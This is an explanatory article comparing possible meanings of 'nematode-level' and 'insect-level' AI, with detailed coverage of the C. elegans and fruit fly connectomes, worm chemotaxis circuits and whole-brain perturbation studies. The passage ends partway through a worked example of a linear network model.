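# From nematode-level to insect-level AI: what simple nervous systems show about AI milestones

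## What nematode-level and insect-level AI could mean

"Nematode-level AI" and "insect-level AI" are informal names for milestones at which a machine would match a roundworm or an insect in some respect. The names imply a ranking, with the worm near the bottom, flies and bees above it, and mice and humans higher still. The worm is nearly always *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long, because biologists mapped its nervous system before any other animal's.

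The adult hermaphrodite of the nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. Forty years later, no computer simulation reproduces everything the worm does, and Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, reports that biologists still do not know what many of its neurons are for. Meanwhile, engineers have built AI systems that outperform people on many tasks, including some research mathematics, without copying any animal's nervous system. If nematode-level AI is the first milestone, the field seems to have skipped it, but "nematode-level" can mean quite different things, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

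### The parts of a nervous system

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, combines them and passes signals on to other neurons, muscles or glands. In many animals, neurons signal mostly in spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing jumps in voltage. But in worms, probably only a few neurons spike, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Others, such as most motor neurons, seem to rely on graded signalling, in which the voltage rises and falls continuously.

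Neurons affect one another in several ways. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases molecules (neurotransmitters) that excite or inhibit the next, so the signal runs one way. A gap junction is a direct electrical link between two cells, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), like most models of the worm, treats the link as two-way. A neuron can also release neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins, into the surrounding tissue, where they can act on neurons it has no synapse with.

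A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In practice, "connections" usually means synapses. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines a connectome as the brain's synaptic wiring diagram. Neuropeptide signals can't be traced through this wiring, so *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps them as a separate network.

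Electron microscopy is one of a few techniques that provide most of the evidence about small nervous systems. It produces images of very thin slices of dead, preserved tissue, sharp enough to show single synapses. In the images in *The Structure of the Ventral Nerve Cord*, a chemical synapse appears as a dark patch with tiny sacs beside it, and a gap junction appears as a stretch where two membranes nearly touch. Electron microscopy shows where the connections are, but very little about how strong they are or which molecules they use.

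Calcium imaging records neural activity in living animals, using proteins that glow when calcium enters a neuron. It can follow many neurons at once, but often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings in the worm cover roughly half of its nervous system.

Optogenetics lets an experimenter switch genetically modified neurons on or off with light. If a behaviour disappears when the experimenter silences a neuron, that neuron plays some part in producing it. Passive recording cannot provide this kind of causal evidence.

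### How large these nervous systems are

Biologists agree fairly well on how many neurons the worm has, but much less on how many synapses. Some sources give 300 neurons because two of the 302 have no connections in the reconstruction they use. The 1986 map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. *Nervous System*, a page of the online anatomy reference WormAtlas, gives about 6,400 chemical synapses. *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* uses another reconstruction, with 20,589. Some of the spread probably comes from different counting rules as well as better tracing. For example, Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, weighted each synapse by the number of consecutive slices it spans.

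The fruit fly figures are more recent. Winding and colleagues mapped a larva's brain, and Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped an adult female's. Their software detected around 130 million synapses in the adult brain, of which 54.5 million link neurons in the finished diagram.

The honeybee's neuron and synapse counts are only estimates. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* lists about 960,000 neurons, *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives 810,000 for workers, and Albert Cardona, one of the scientists who mapped the fly larva, has quoted a count of roughly 613,000 brain cells. The commonly cited figure of one billion synapses, which appears in *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery*, is a round number.

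| Animal | Neurons | Chemical synapses | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, adult hermaphrodite | 302 | about 5,000 to 20,600, depending on the reconstruction | whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,016 | about 548,000 | brain, including the neurons that bring signals into it |
| Adult fruit fly, female | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | brain |
| Honeybee | about 610,000 to 960,000 | about 1 billion (rough estimate) | brain |

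The last column matters when comparing rows because the insect figures here leave out the ventral nerve cord, which has some of the functions of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues have since mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025).

"Insect-level" also covers a wide range of brain sizes. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports 1.2 million brain neurons for the cockroach and about 10,000 brain cells or fewer for the smallest insects. Those tiny insects still fly, mate and search for hosts, so a neuron count is a poor guide to what an animal can do.

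### Three readings of "animal-level"

Nematode-level or insect-level AI could mean equal computing power, with the machine performing about as many operations a second as the animal's nervous system. This is the least demanding interpretation, at least for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, a range that covers models of the cell as a single point and as five connected compartments. At that rate, the worm's 302 neurons would need roughly 0.1 to 1.2 billion operations a second, and the adult fly's brain about 40 to 560 billion. One modern graphics processor can manage either. Jeff Kaufman observed in *Whole Brain Emulation* in 2011 that computers already had the capacity to simulate 302 neurons. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that a neuron does little more than these simplified models capture.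 If the chemistry inside the cell turns out to matter, the simulation would need more operations.

Another possible meaning is equal behaviour, where the machine does what the animal does by any means. It is hard to decide how much of the animal's behaviour to require, because a machine can match one behaviour and none of the others. A worm, for example, crawls, reverses, follows chemical and temperature gradients, learns to avoid smells associated with harm, and has sleep-like states.

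On the strictest reading, same mechanism, a model has to produce the behaviour through the same causes as the animal's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues also draw their line between simulation and emulation here, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Both a simulation and an emulation match their target's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions. A simulation may do so through different internal steps, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

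Their illustration is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, because the text holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

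This definition depends on the "chosen level of biophysical detail", and nobody yet knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the capacity of connections to change, and the treatment of chemicals that adjust whole circuits. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They treat faithfulness separately, so a model can have the right kinds of parts to qualify as an emulation and still predict the animal badly.

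A simple robot shows how much these interpretations differ. Suppose it has two wheels and a chemical sensor, and an odour source in the room stands in for food. Its program compares each sensor reading with the previous one. If the odour is getting stronger, the robot drives straight on; if it is getting weaker, the robot turns by a random angle and tries again. Suppose also that it reaches the source about as reliably as a worm on a dish reaches its food, and by a similarly crooked path.

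For this one task, the robot meets the equal-behaviour reading. It needs only a few operations per sensor reading, so it could run on a chip far too slow to meet the computing-power reading. If the same program ran on a laptop, the robot would also have worm-level computing power, although it would drive in the same way. In both cases it fails on mechanism. Removing a particular neuron from a worm may change its search in a particular way, but the robot can't be used to predict that change because no part of it corresponds to that neuron.

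Smithsonian Magazine described a Lego robot that runs software based on the worm's wiring. The software came from OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal. The robot borrows something from the worm's mechanism, but a wiring diagram is only part of a mechanism, and the robot has wheels where the worm has muscles and a flexible body, so the origin of its software doesn't show that it works as a worm does.

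### What would count as a good simulation

Michael Skuhersky, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, set out a demanding standard for such simulations in a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. A good simulation replicates what the nervous system does and reliably predicts the future activity of a real nervous system that starts from the same conditions. A simulated worm on simulated agar, the jelly on which laboratories keep worms, should behave like a real worm on real agar. It should respond as the real worm would when someone pokes it or shines a light on it, and it should keep behaving like a worm without accumulating error over time.

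The conditions about disturbance and drift are the hardest to meet. With enough adjustable parameters, a modeller can tune almost any network to fit one recording. Testing the model on a disturbance left out of the tuning shows whether it can do more than reproduce that recording. Drift is hard to avoid because a simulation computes each state from the previous one, so an early error affects every later state.

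Skuhersky gives no figure for how closely a simulation must match a real worm. Two real worms on the same plate will take different paths, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that some chemical synapses differ even between genetically identical animals. A fair test would probably measure whether the simulation differs from real worms more than real worms differ from one another.

Under his standard, a model must match activity inside the nervous system as well as behaviour. It does not strictly have to use the same mechanism, so in principle an opaque network trained on enough recordings could pass. In practice, there are so many possible disturbances that a model that handled nearly all of them correctly would very likely have captured most of the causes.

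A connectome on its own falls far short of this standard. Skuhersky points out that it shows which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are, how each cell stores charge, at what threshold it fires, or how any of this changes as the animal learns. Modellers may even have to guess whether a connection excites or inhibits. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that direct electrical evidence on this is still lacking for the worm's synapses, and that modellers commonly assume that 26 of its neurons are inhibitory.

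### Two questions about a path

The question of whether there is a path from the worm through the insect to advanced AI contains two questions. The first is whether success with the worm would help with the fly, and the second is whether success with either would help build AI.

If the levels refer to computing power, studying the worm teaches us nothing about the fly, whose brain simply needs a few hundred times as many operations. If they refer to working by the same mechanisms as the animal, there is a serious case for starting small. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes applying new tools to entire brains, beginning with *C. elegans*, to learn how molecules give rise to neural activity and how neurons give rise to behaviour. This would mean combining several kinds of experiment on the same animal with data from many animals, which is at least imaginable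 for a worm with 302 neurons. If the resulting model still failed, the missing ingredient would be easier to find than in a model of the fly's 139,255 neurons.

In Asterisk, Skuhersky adds that light microscopes can image only about 750 microns into tissue, so researchers can hope to record a whole brain only in very small animals. They would have to learn from these animals how to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, then apply what they learned to brains too large to record. This is a good reason to study small brains before mammalian ones, but a weaker reason to finish the worm before starting on the fly, because he counts the fly's brain among those small enough to record.

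There is also reason to doubt how much would carry over from the worm to the fly. A rule learned from neurons with graded signals may not hold for neurons that spike. Researchers also aren't waiting for a complete account of the worm before turning to other animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend detailed work on the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly together, and the Allen Institute reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and fly brains. The instruments, experimental designs and tests of a model seem more likely to transfer from worm to fly than any finished account of the worm itself.

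Whether understanding simple nervous systems helps with AI is a separate question. "Help" could mean that engineers must understand a simple nervous system before they can build capable AI, or only that they might borrow something useful from one. People in the field mostly make the weaker claim. The Allen Institute suggests that brain emulation may lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention a hope that systems built like human brains would be easier to align with human values. Both ideas are based on human brains, which are very different from those of worms and flies.

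The insect evidence closest to AI design so far comes from Winding and colleagues, who found shortcuts across layers and nested loops in the fly larva's brain that resemble features of advanced artificial networks. The resemblance might mean that insect brains hold further designs worth copying. It is also evidence that engineers can arrive at such designs without a map of the brain, because the artificial networks had these features before anyone had completely mapped the larva's brain.

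## What a nematode can do, and one behaviour traced to its neurons

The wheeled robot described earlier shares only one behaviour with a worm: it can find the source of a smell. To be nematode-level in the sense of equal behaviour, a machine would have to do everything else a worm does. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* lists crawling, foraging, feeding, backing away from touch, and moving in response to smell, taste and temperature. Worms also sleep, lay eggs and mate. On food, they alternate between roaming, when they travel quickly across the patch, and dwelling, when they stay in a small area and mostly eat. These states can last for minutes, so a machine would have to match their duration as well as the worm's individual movements.

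Some behaviours also depend on the animal's sex. Males search for mates by following a pheromone. *Efficient pheromone navigation via antagonistic detectors in Caenorhabditis elegans male* models this search with two detectors, one in the head and one in the tail.

Standard experiments can miss parts of even familiar behaviours. The usual test of attraction to a smell immobilises worms once they reach the source, so it can't show what they would do next. *Immobilization-free chemotaxis analysis reveals the novel behavioral mode of “leaving”* (Onoue, Kyoda and Onami, 2026) reports that when worms could keep moving, 62% of those that approached a patch of isoamyl alcohol left it again. A robot that stopped at the source would do well on the usual test but behave unlike most of the worms in this experiment.

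### Learning and memory

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus that has no consequence. When an experimenter taps the dish, a worm usually backs up. After many taps, it backs up a shorter distance or ignores the tap. A different stimulus, such as an electric shock, can bring the response back, which suggests that the worm isn't just tired.

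Worms can also associate their surroundings with food. A worm that has been feeding at one temperature later tends to move toward it. Luo, Wen and colleagues, in *Dynamic encoding of perception, memory and movement*, studied a similar memory for salt. When moving through a salt gradient, their worms went up or down it toward the concentration they had grown up in. Worms that have starved at a given concentration tend to avoid it afterwards, so they seem to link the salt with whether there was food. The first result alone would not show this, because a preference for the familiar could also explain it.

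### Measuring how a worm moves

To judge whether a simulated worm moves like a real one, researchers need to describe movement in numbers. Stephens, Johnson–Kerner and colleagues (2007), in *Dimensionality and dynamics in the behavior of C. elegans*, filmed worms crawling freely on agar. Their software drew a curve down the middle of each worm and measured the body's angle at 100 evenly spaced points from head to tail. They then rotated each image so that the average angle was zero, which made the angles describe the worm's shape regardless of which way it was facing.

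Neighbouring parts of the body bend together, so a worm never adopts most of the shapes that 100 independent angles would allow. Using 60,000 images of eight worms, Stephens and his co-authors calculated how the angles vary together, and looked for the few patterns of bending that account for most of the variation. Four patterns, which they called eigenworms, accounted for 95% of the variance. The worm's posture is then approximately

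θ(s) ≈ a₁u₁(s) + a₂u₂(s) + a₃u₃(s) + a₄u₄(s)

Here θ(s) is the angle of the body at position s between head and tail. Each u is an eigenworm, and each a is the amount of that eigenworm in the current posture. Four numbers can therefore replace 100 with little loss.

The first two eigenworms are wavy shapes that combine to make a wave travelling along the body. As the worm crawls, the point (a₁, a₂) moves around a ring, in one direction when the worm goes forward and in the other when it reverses. The faster the point moves, the faster the worm crawls. Large values of a₃ correspond to the deep, omega-shaped bend that worms make in a sharp turn. These links are good evidence that the eigenworms describe real features of the worm's movement, because they were calculated without any information about its position or heading.

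The same four shapes still captured about 95% of the variance when worms responded to intense heat. *Automated behavioural fingerprinting of C. elegans mutants* (2013) reports that shapes derived from normal worms also describe mutants, even very uncoordinated ones.

Predicting how posture will change takes more than four numbers. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) describes foraging as a chaotic system with seven dimensions, plus six more when there are bacteria to eat. Small differences at the start grow quickly in a chaotic system, so even an excellent model could not predict one worm's path for long. The standard labels of "forward", "reverse" and "turn" are also too coarse for a serious comparison between a simulation and a worm. Two stretches of forward crawling can differ almost as much as a turn differs from a reversal (*Adaptive, locally-linear models of complex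 dynamics*, 2018), so a simulation could produce each behaviour at the right rate and still move quite unlike a worm.

Measuring posture also showed that some of the worm's apparent randomness has a cause. Stephens and colleagues warmed worms very slightly with pulses from an infrared laser. Pulses timed to one point in the worm's side-to-side head swing biased it to turn one way, and pulses at the opposite point biased it to turn the other way. The timed pulses changed the turning of 13 of 20 worms, compared with only 1 of 20 when the pulses came at random points in the swing. An experimenter who didn't track the head swing would probably have concluded that the worms were turning at random.

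### How a worm climbs a gradient

Chemotaxis is movement toward or away from a chemical. A worm's smell neurons end at the tip of its nose, so it can't compare the odour at two widely separated places at once. Like the wheeled robot, it has to compare each reading with an earlier one.

A worm crawls forward in runs separated by reorientations, in which it backs up for several seconds, bends its head sharply to one side, and sets off in a new direction. As Dunn, Conery and Lockery explain in *Circuit Optimization Predicts Dynamic Networks for Chemosensory Orientation*, the worm prolongs runs that take it up a chemical gradient and shortens runs that take it down. Biologists call this a biased random walk, and it works even if the direction of every new run is random.

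Suppose, for illustration, that a worm crawls at 0.2 mm/s, and its runs last 30 seconds when it is going up the gradient and 15 seconds when it is going down. An upward run covers 6 mm and a downward run 3 mm. If the two alternate, the worm gains 3 mm every 45 seconds, a net drift of about 0.07 mm/s, or a third of its crawling speed. If both kinds of run lasted equally long, the net drift would be zero however fast the worm crawled.

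This calculation overestimates the drift because it assumes that the worm always travels straight up or down the gradient. If each run starts in a random direction on the dish, on average only about 64% (2/π) of the distance travelled is along the gradient, and the drift falls to about 0.04 mm/s. The worm would take around 16 minutes to reach a source 40 mm away, compared with just over three minutes in a straight line. Time spent reversing would slow it further.

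Real worms improve on this in other ways. They "weathervane", gradually curving toward the better side while crawling forward. Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, argue that the turns aren't random either. They filmed worms moving toward butanone, an attractive odour, or away from octanol, a repellent one, on 17 or 18 dishes with 20 to 100 worms each. They then paired each worm's real heading before a reorientation with the change of direction from a different reorientation in the same video. The real turns improved the worms' headings more often than these shuffled turns did. Worms that were further off course also made larger turns, and worms seeking butanone turned to the correct side slightly more often than shuffling would predict.

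*State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025) proposes instead that worms switch between a steering state and a turning state, and that smell influences when they switch, which can make their turns look directed. The version published in PNAS in June 2026 reports that state switching helps worms climb gradients, based on modelling and experiments with genetically altered worms. Both accounts could be partly right. State switching might explain why worms make bigger turns when they are further off course, but it seems less able to explain why they favour the correct side. The effects of removing particular neurons also suggest that worms direct some of their turns.

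### From the nose to the turn

Biologists give most worm neurons short names of three or four letters, sometimes with extra letters for position. The worm senses salt mainly with a pair of neurons called ASE. *A neural network model generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* explains that the left one responds when salt rises and the right one when it falls. In *Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans*, Itskovits, Ruach and colleagues (2018) found that two types of neuron respond differently to some attractive odours. AWA signals the gradient in irregular pulses, while AWC signals it in a graded way and prompts an immediate turn when the odour weakens.

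These signals pass through interneurons, which link sensory neurons to other neurons, and reach the neurons that control the head and the direction of crawling. For salt, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* gives a route from ASE through the interneurons AIY and AIZ to SMB, a group of neurons that helps bend the head. Experiments that change the neurons support some of these steps, but others are still inferences.

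| Step | Neurons | Evidence from changing the neurons | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an odour | ASH, AWC | Inactivating ASH makes octanol less repellent; inactivating AWC makes it less attractive | How later neurons weigh the two signals |
| Passing the signal on | AIY, AIZ and other interneurons | Earlier experiments identified interneurons that worms need in order to navigate | The full route from each sensory neuron to the turn |
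| Ending a forward run | RIM, SIA | Activating RIM triggers reversals; silencing SIA weakens the link between a worm's heading and when it reorients | That a fall in SIA activity carries the odour signal |
| Choosing a side | SAA, SMD | Killing SAA or silencing SMD makes correct turns less common | That SAA activity during the reversal sets the side of the coming turn |
| Making the turn | SMD, RIV, RMD | Silencing SMD or RIV changes the angle of the turn | The role of RMD, which is active during turns |

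Most of the evidence in the last three rows comes from Kramer and her co-authors, who also used calcium imaging on 32 moving worms and found that neurons become active in a consistent order during each reorientation. SAA's activity during the reversal differs depending on which way the worm is about to turn. This evidence is fairly weak by itself, though. A model predicted the side of the turn better from SAA activity and head movements than from head movements alone, but the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

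The experiments that removed SAA are more convincing. Worms without it started their forward runs in apparently random directions. This shows that worms need SAA to direct their turns, but SAA might only supply information that other neurons use to set the direction.

The results for two other types of neuron, AUA and RME, show why researchers need to both activate and silence neurons. Activating either type made worms reverse more often, but silencing either had no clear effect on how often they reversed. So each type can trigger a reversal, but the worm can evidently start one without it.

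SMB's role is harder to interpret. Its activity changes with odour, and it sits at the end of the proposed salt route, but silencing it alone didn't affect the navigation behaviours that Kramer and colleagues measured. They suggest that other neurons may carry similar signals in parallel. Salt navigation and odour navigation may also depend on SMB to different degrees.

The circuit also depends on tyramine, a chemical signal. Kramer's team tested more than 50 kinds of mutant and found that worms unable to make tyramine were bad at navigating by smell. Restoring production in the RIM neurons fixed this, but restoring it in the RIC neurons did not reliably help. Worms without tyramine still weathervaned normally, but they were worse at timing their reorientations and matching the size of each turn to their error. Like a neuropeptide, tyramine can reach neurons that have no synapse from RIM.

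### What circuit models add

A model can show whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. Izquierdo and Lockery used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best candidates, to design small networks that steer up a gradient. Two sensory neurons and two motor neurons in the neck were enough for realistic steering. The real worm may use more than these four neurons, and a model that steers like a worm doesn't necessarily show what the worm's interneurons do.

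Sharp turns are harder to model. *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* uses the worm's wiring to combine gradual steering with random turns. Strengthening the response of the model's right ASE neuron made it turn sharply after large falls in salt. However, the model can't reproduce real reversals because it doesn't include backward movement, and it leaves out the mechanics of the body. A newer model, *A dynamical circuit model for C. elegans chemotaxis with emergent sharp turns* (2026), also addresses sharp turns, which, as its title indicates, emerge from the circuit's dynamics.

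The right ASE neuron guides worms both up and down salt gradients, so the effect of its signal must change. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* proposes that the neuron's connection to AIY can switch between inhibiting and exciting it. Switching this connection in the model reverses the simulated worm's salt preference, as experience does in real worms. This makes the mechanism plausible, but reviewers pointed out that the modellers set the connection's state in advance, so the model shows how a stored memory could change behaviour but not how the worm forms the memory. They also noted that the rhythm of the model's body bends comes from outside the circuit.

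### What remains unexplained

Biologists still can't fully explain how the same neurons serve several behaviours. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* lists the neurons involved in five behaviours, and the lists overlap. Kramer and her co-authors found that some RMD neurons reverse their timing relative to head bends when the worm switches from forward to backward crawling. So a neuron's effect may depend on what the rest of the circuit is doing. Even the switch between forward and backward isn't settled. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, note that experiments have identified several neurons that drive each direction, but that how they work together isn't yet understood.

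The same stimulus can also produce opposite responses. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that octanol attracts worms at low concentrations and repels them at high ones. Two types of sensory neuron at least partly explain the switch. The response of ASH, which drives avoidance, grows with concentration, while the response of AWC, which drives attraction, stays about the same over a tenfold range. Avoidance should therefore outweigh attraction as the odour gets stronger.

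Behaviour is harder to explain when the worm's internal state changes, because its response can change while the stimulus stays the same. *How taste cells can control a whole animal's foraging strategy* (2021) describes one example. A worm first moves toward salt, guided by the neuron that responds to rising concentrations. If it finds no food after a few minutes, that neuron becomes less sensitive and the one for falling concentrations takes over, causing sharp turns that keep the worm on the salt. Later, two more sensory cells help drive it away. The researchers used a model as well as experiments, and concluded that much of the change occurs in the sensory neurons themselves.

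The effects of tyramine suggest that internal signals can also act much more widely. In worms that couldn't make tyramine, many neurons behaved abnormally, and these neurons were more likely than chance to carry tyramine receptors. But most of the neurons with receptors showed no significant change. Kramer and her co-authors suggest that tyramine's effects may depend on context. If so, knowing where its receptors are isn't enough to predict what it does.

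## The worm's wiring diagram and the signals it leaves out

Tyramine is one of many signals that don't appear in the worm's wiring diagram. Many attempts to model the worm still start from that diagram because it is the most complete record of which neurons can influence which. How well these models can work depends on how much of the worm's neural activity follows from its wiring. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers activate neurons one at a time and compare the responses with the diagram.

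### Making the map

Sydney Brenner and his colleagues began studying *C. elegans* in the 1960s, partly because it was small enough to map by hand. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* reports that the worm is only about 70 microns wide. The group traced each neuron through a series of printed electron microscope images.

White and colleagues assembled their 1986 map from several worms because no single series of slices covered a whole animal. The map had a large gap in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerve fibres that runs along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* criticises early attempts to complete the diagram for assuming, without justification, that some traced neurons were typical of others. Emmons (2015) writes in *The beginning of connectomics* that 26 years passed before better computers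 and other developments made new studies of this kind possible.

In 2019, Cook and colleagues published maps of both sexes. They reconstructed the male's head from a new series of slices but reinterpreted the old prints for the hermaphrodite, so the standard map of 302 neurons still depends heavily on worms that Brenner's group sliced decades ago. They also included connections to muscles and other organs, which brings the hermaphrodite diagram to 460 nodes. The male has 385 neurons, according to The Scientist's *Biologists Create New Maps of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons*. When Emmons analysed the updated maps in 2024, he found that the connections fell into ten communities that he could match with broad categories of behaviour, so the wiring is clearly related to what neurons do.

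In 2021, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues compared individual worms. *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* describes their sample as eight genetically identical hermaphrodites, at ages from hatching to adulthood. In each worm they reconstructed the nerve ring, where most of the worm's neurons meet, and a nearby cluster of neurons. *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome* reports 775 connections in the newly hatched worm and 2,193 and 2,189 in the two adults, counting each pair of cells with at least one chemical synapse between them as one connection.

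The two adults differ in their connections even though their totals are almost identical. *Structural Properties* had earlier described the worm's connections as stereotyped from animal to animal, but Witvliet's team found enough differences between individuals to make each brain partly unique. A modeller who copies one worm's wiring will therefore include some connections that its genetically identical siblings lack.

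### What the images don't show

All of these maps lack the information Skuhersky lists, including the strength of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers have methods for filling some of the gaps, but these methods don't always work.

One way to predict whether a synapse excites or inhibits is to look at the genes that the two neurons express. The neuron SAAD, for example, releases acetylcholine, which usually excites. But its target OLL has a receptor that lets in chloride when acetylcholine binds to it, so biologists predicted that SAAD would inhibit OLL, and later experiments confirmed it. The same reasoning fails for the connection from AFD to AIY. AFD can inhibit AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide.

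Modellers need recordings from living cells to determine their electrical properties. Morrison and Young took the layout of their premotor circuit from the connectome, but had to deduce its physiological parameters from whole-brain imaging and voltage-clamp recordings, in which an electrode holds a cell's voltage steady and measures the current.

Learning is harder to add because it changes the connections themselves. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a one-minute trial, so even a map of neural activity in living worms, averaged over trials, can't explain how behaviour changes over seconds or minutes. The study used a model in which one neuron's influence on another can vary from moment to moment. A summary of the work, *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity*,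 reports that the connectivity of some interneurons shifted without any obvious change in the neurons' activity. The study inferred these shifts from the model and didn't observe synapses changing.

### Activating one neuron at a time

Activating a neuron and watching the others shows more directly how it affects them. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this throughout the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons carried light-sensitive proteins to activate them, a calcium indicator to show their activity, and coloured markers to help identify each cell.

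The researchers immobilised each worm, awake, under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, software picked a neuron more or less at random, and a laser spot about the size of one neuron lit it for up to half a second. The microscope recorded calcium across the head twice a second. A session lasted up to 40 minutes, long enough for about 80 stimulations, and the team repeated this in 113 worms. For each pair of neurons, they averaged the second neuron's response over the 30 seconds after they stimulated the first, then compared it with recordings in which they stimulated nothing.

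This gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Each direction counts as a separate pair, because a signal from A to B doesn't imply one from B to A. All 302 neurons form 90,902 such pairs, so the atlas covers about a quarter of the pairs in the whole nervous system. Some pairs were measured only once and others up to 59 times.

Of the measured pairs, 1,310 (6%) responded consistently enough to count as functionally connected. Randi and his colleagues used a separate test to identify pairs they could confidently call unconnected. Many pairs passed neither test, so 6% is a lower bound. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably also an underestimate, because a drop in activity is visible only in a neuron that was already active.

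The wiring predicted some of these results. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and the chance of a response fell as the number of steps between neurons grew. But many directly connected pairs showed no response.

This doesn't by itself contradict the diagram, because a signal can take many routes through the network at once, and some may cancel out. To allow for this, the researchers simulated the whole network, basing the strength of each connection on synapse counts, inferring its sign from gene expression, and using standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with stronger predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. However, across all pairs, the predicted response sizes had an R² below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved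 agreement, but it was still poor.

They then repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a defective *unc-31* gene. These worms have trouble releasing dense-core vesicles, the packets that carry neuropeptides and monoamines (signalling molecules such as tyramine and dopamine). The researchers expected signals through ordinary synapses to persist, and many did. But a smaller share of neuron pairs was functionally connected than in normal worms, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

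The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and none receives a direct synapse from it. The shortest routes through the wiring take two or three steps and rely on single points of contact that appear in only one of the four individual connectomes the researchers checked. Such strong responses seem unlikely to depend on connections that most worms don't have.

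Looking for more cases like this, Randi and his colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but could confidently be classed as unconnected in the mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as other signals, so peptides can carry messages within seconds as well as adjust the worm's mood over minutes or hours.

The experiment has important limits. The engineered worms were unhealthy and crawled at about 0.02 mm/s on the drug that switched on their light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 mm/s for normal worms. Responses also varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign. Finally, activating one neuron at a time can't show how neurons act in combination. A proposal for far larger perturbation experiments aims to address this last limit.

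Even so, the atlas's measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in separate worms that the researchers didn't stimulate. These predictions were better than the simulation's and far better than those from synapse counts alone.

### Can the wiring explain the responses after all?

A year later, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and Jonathan Pillow reached a much more favourable conclusion about the connectome in the preprint *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. Leifer had also led the work on the atlas, and the new model used its data. In its simplest form, a model of this type is

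x(t+1) = W x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x(t) is a list of every neuron's activity at time t, u(t) is the outside stimulation, and W is a table of how strongly each neuron influences each other neuron. An entry in W must be zero unless the connectome contains a synapse between the two neurons. The researchers fitted the remaining entries to the recordings.

Such a model can explain results that seem to contradict the wiring. Suppose, for example, that neuron A excites B with strength 0.4 and D with strength 0.8, that D inhibits B with strength −0.5 and excites C with strength 0.5, and that activity lasts only one time step. If an experimenter raises A by one unit, B rises by 0.4 and D by 0.8 at the next step. One step later, D's inhibition lowers B by 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so B's average response over the two steps is zero despite its direct synapse from A. D also raises C by 0.4, although C has no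 synapse from A.

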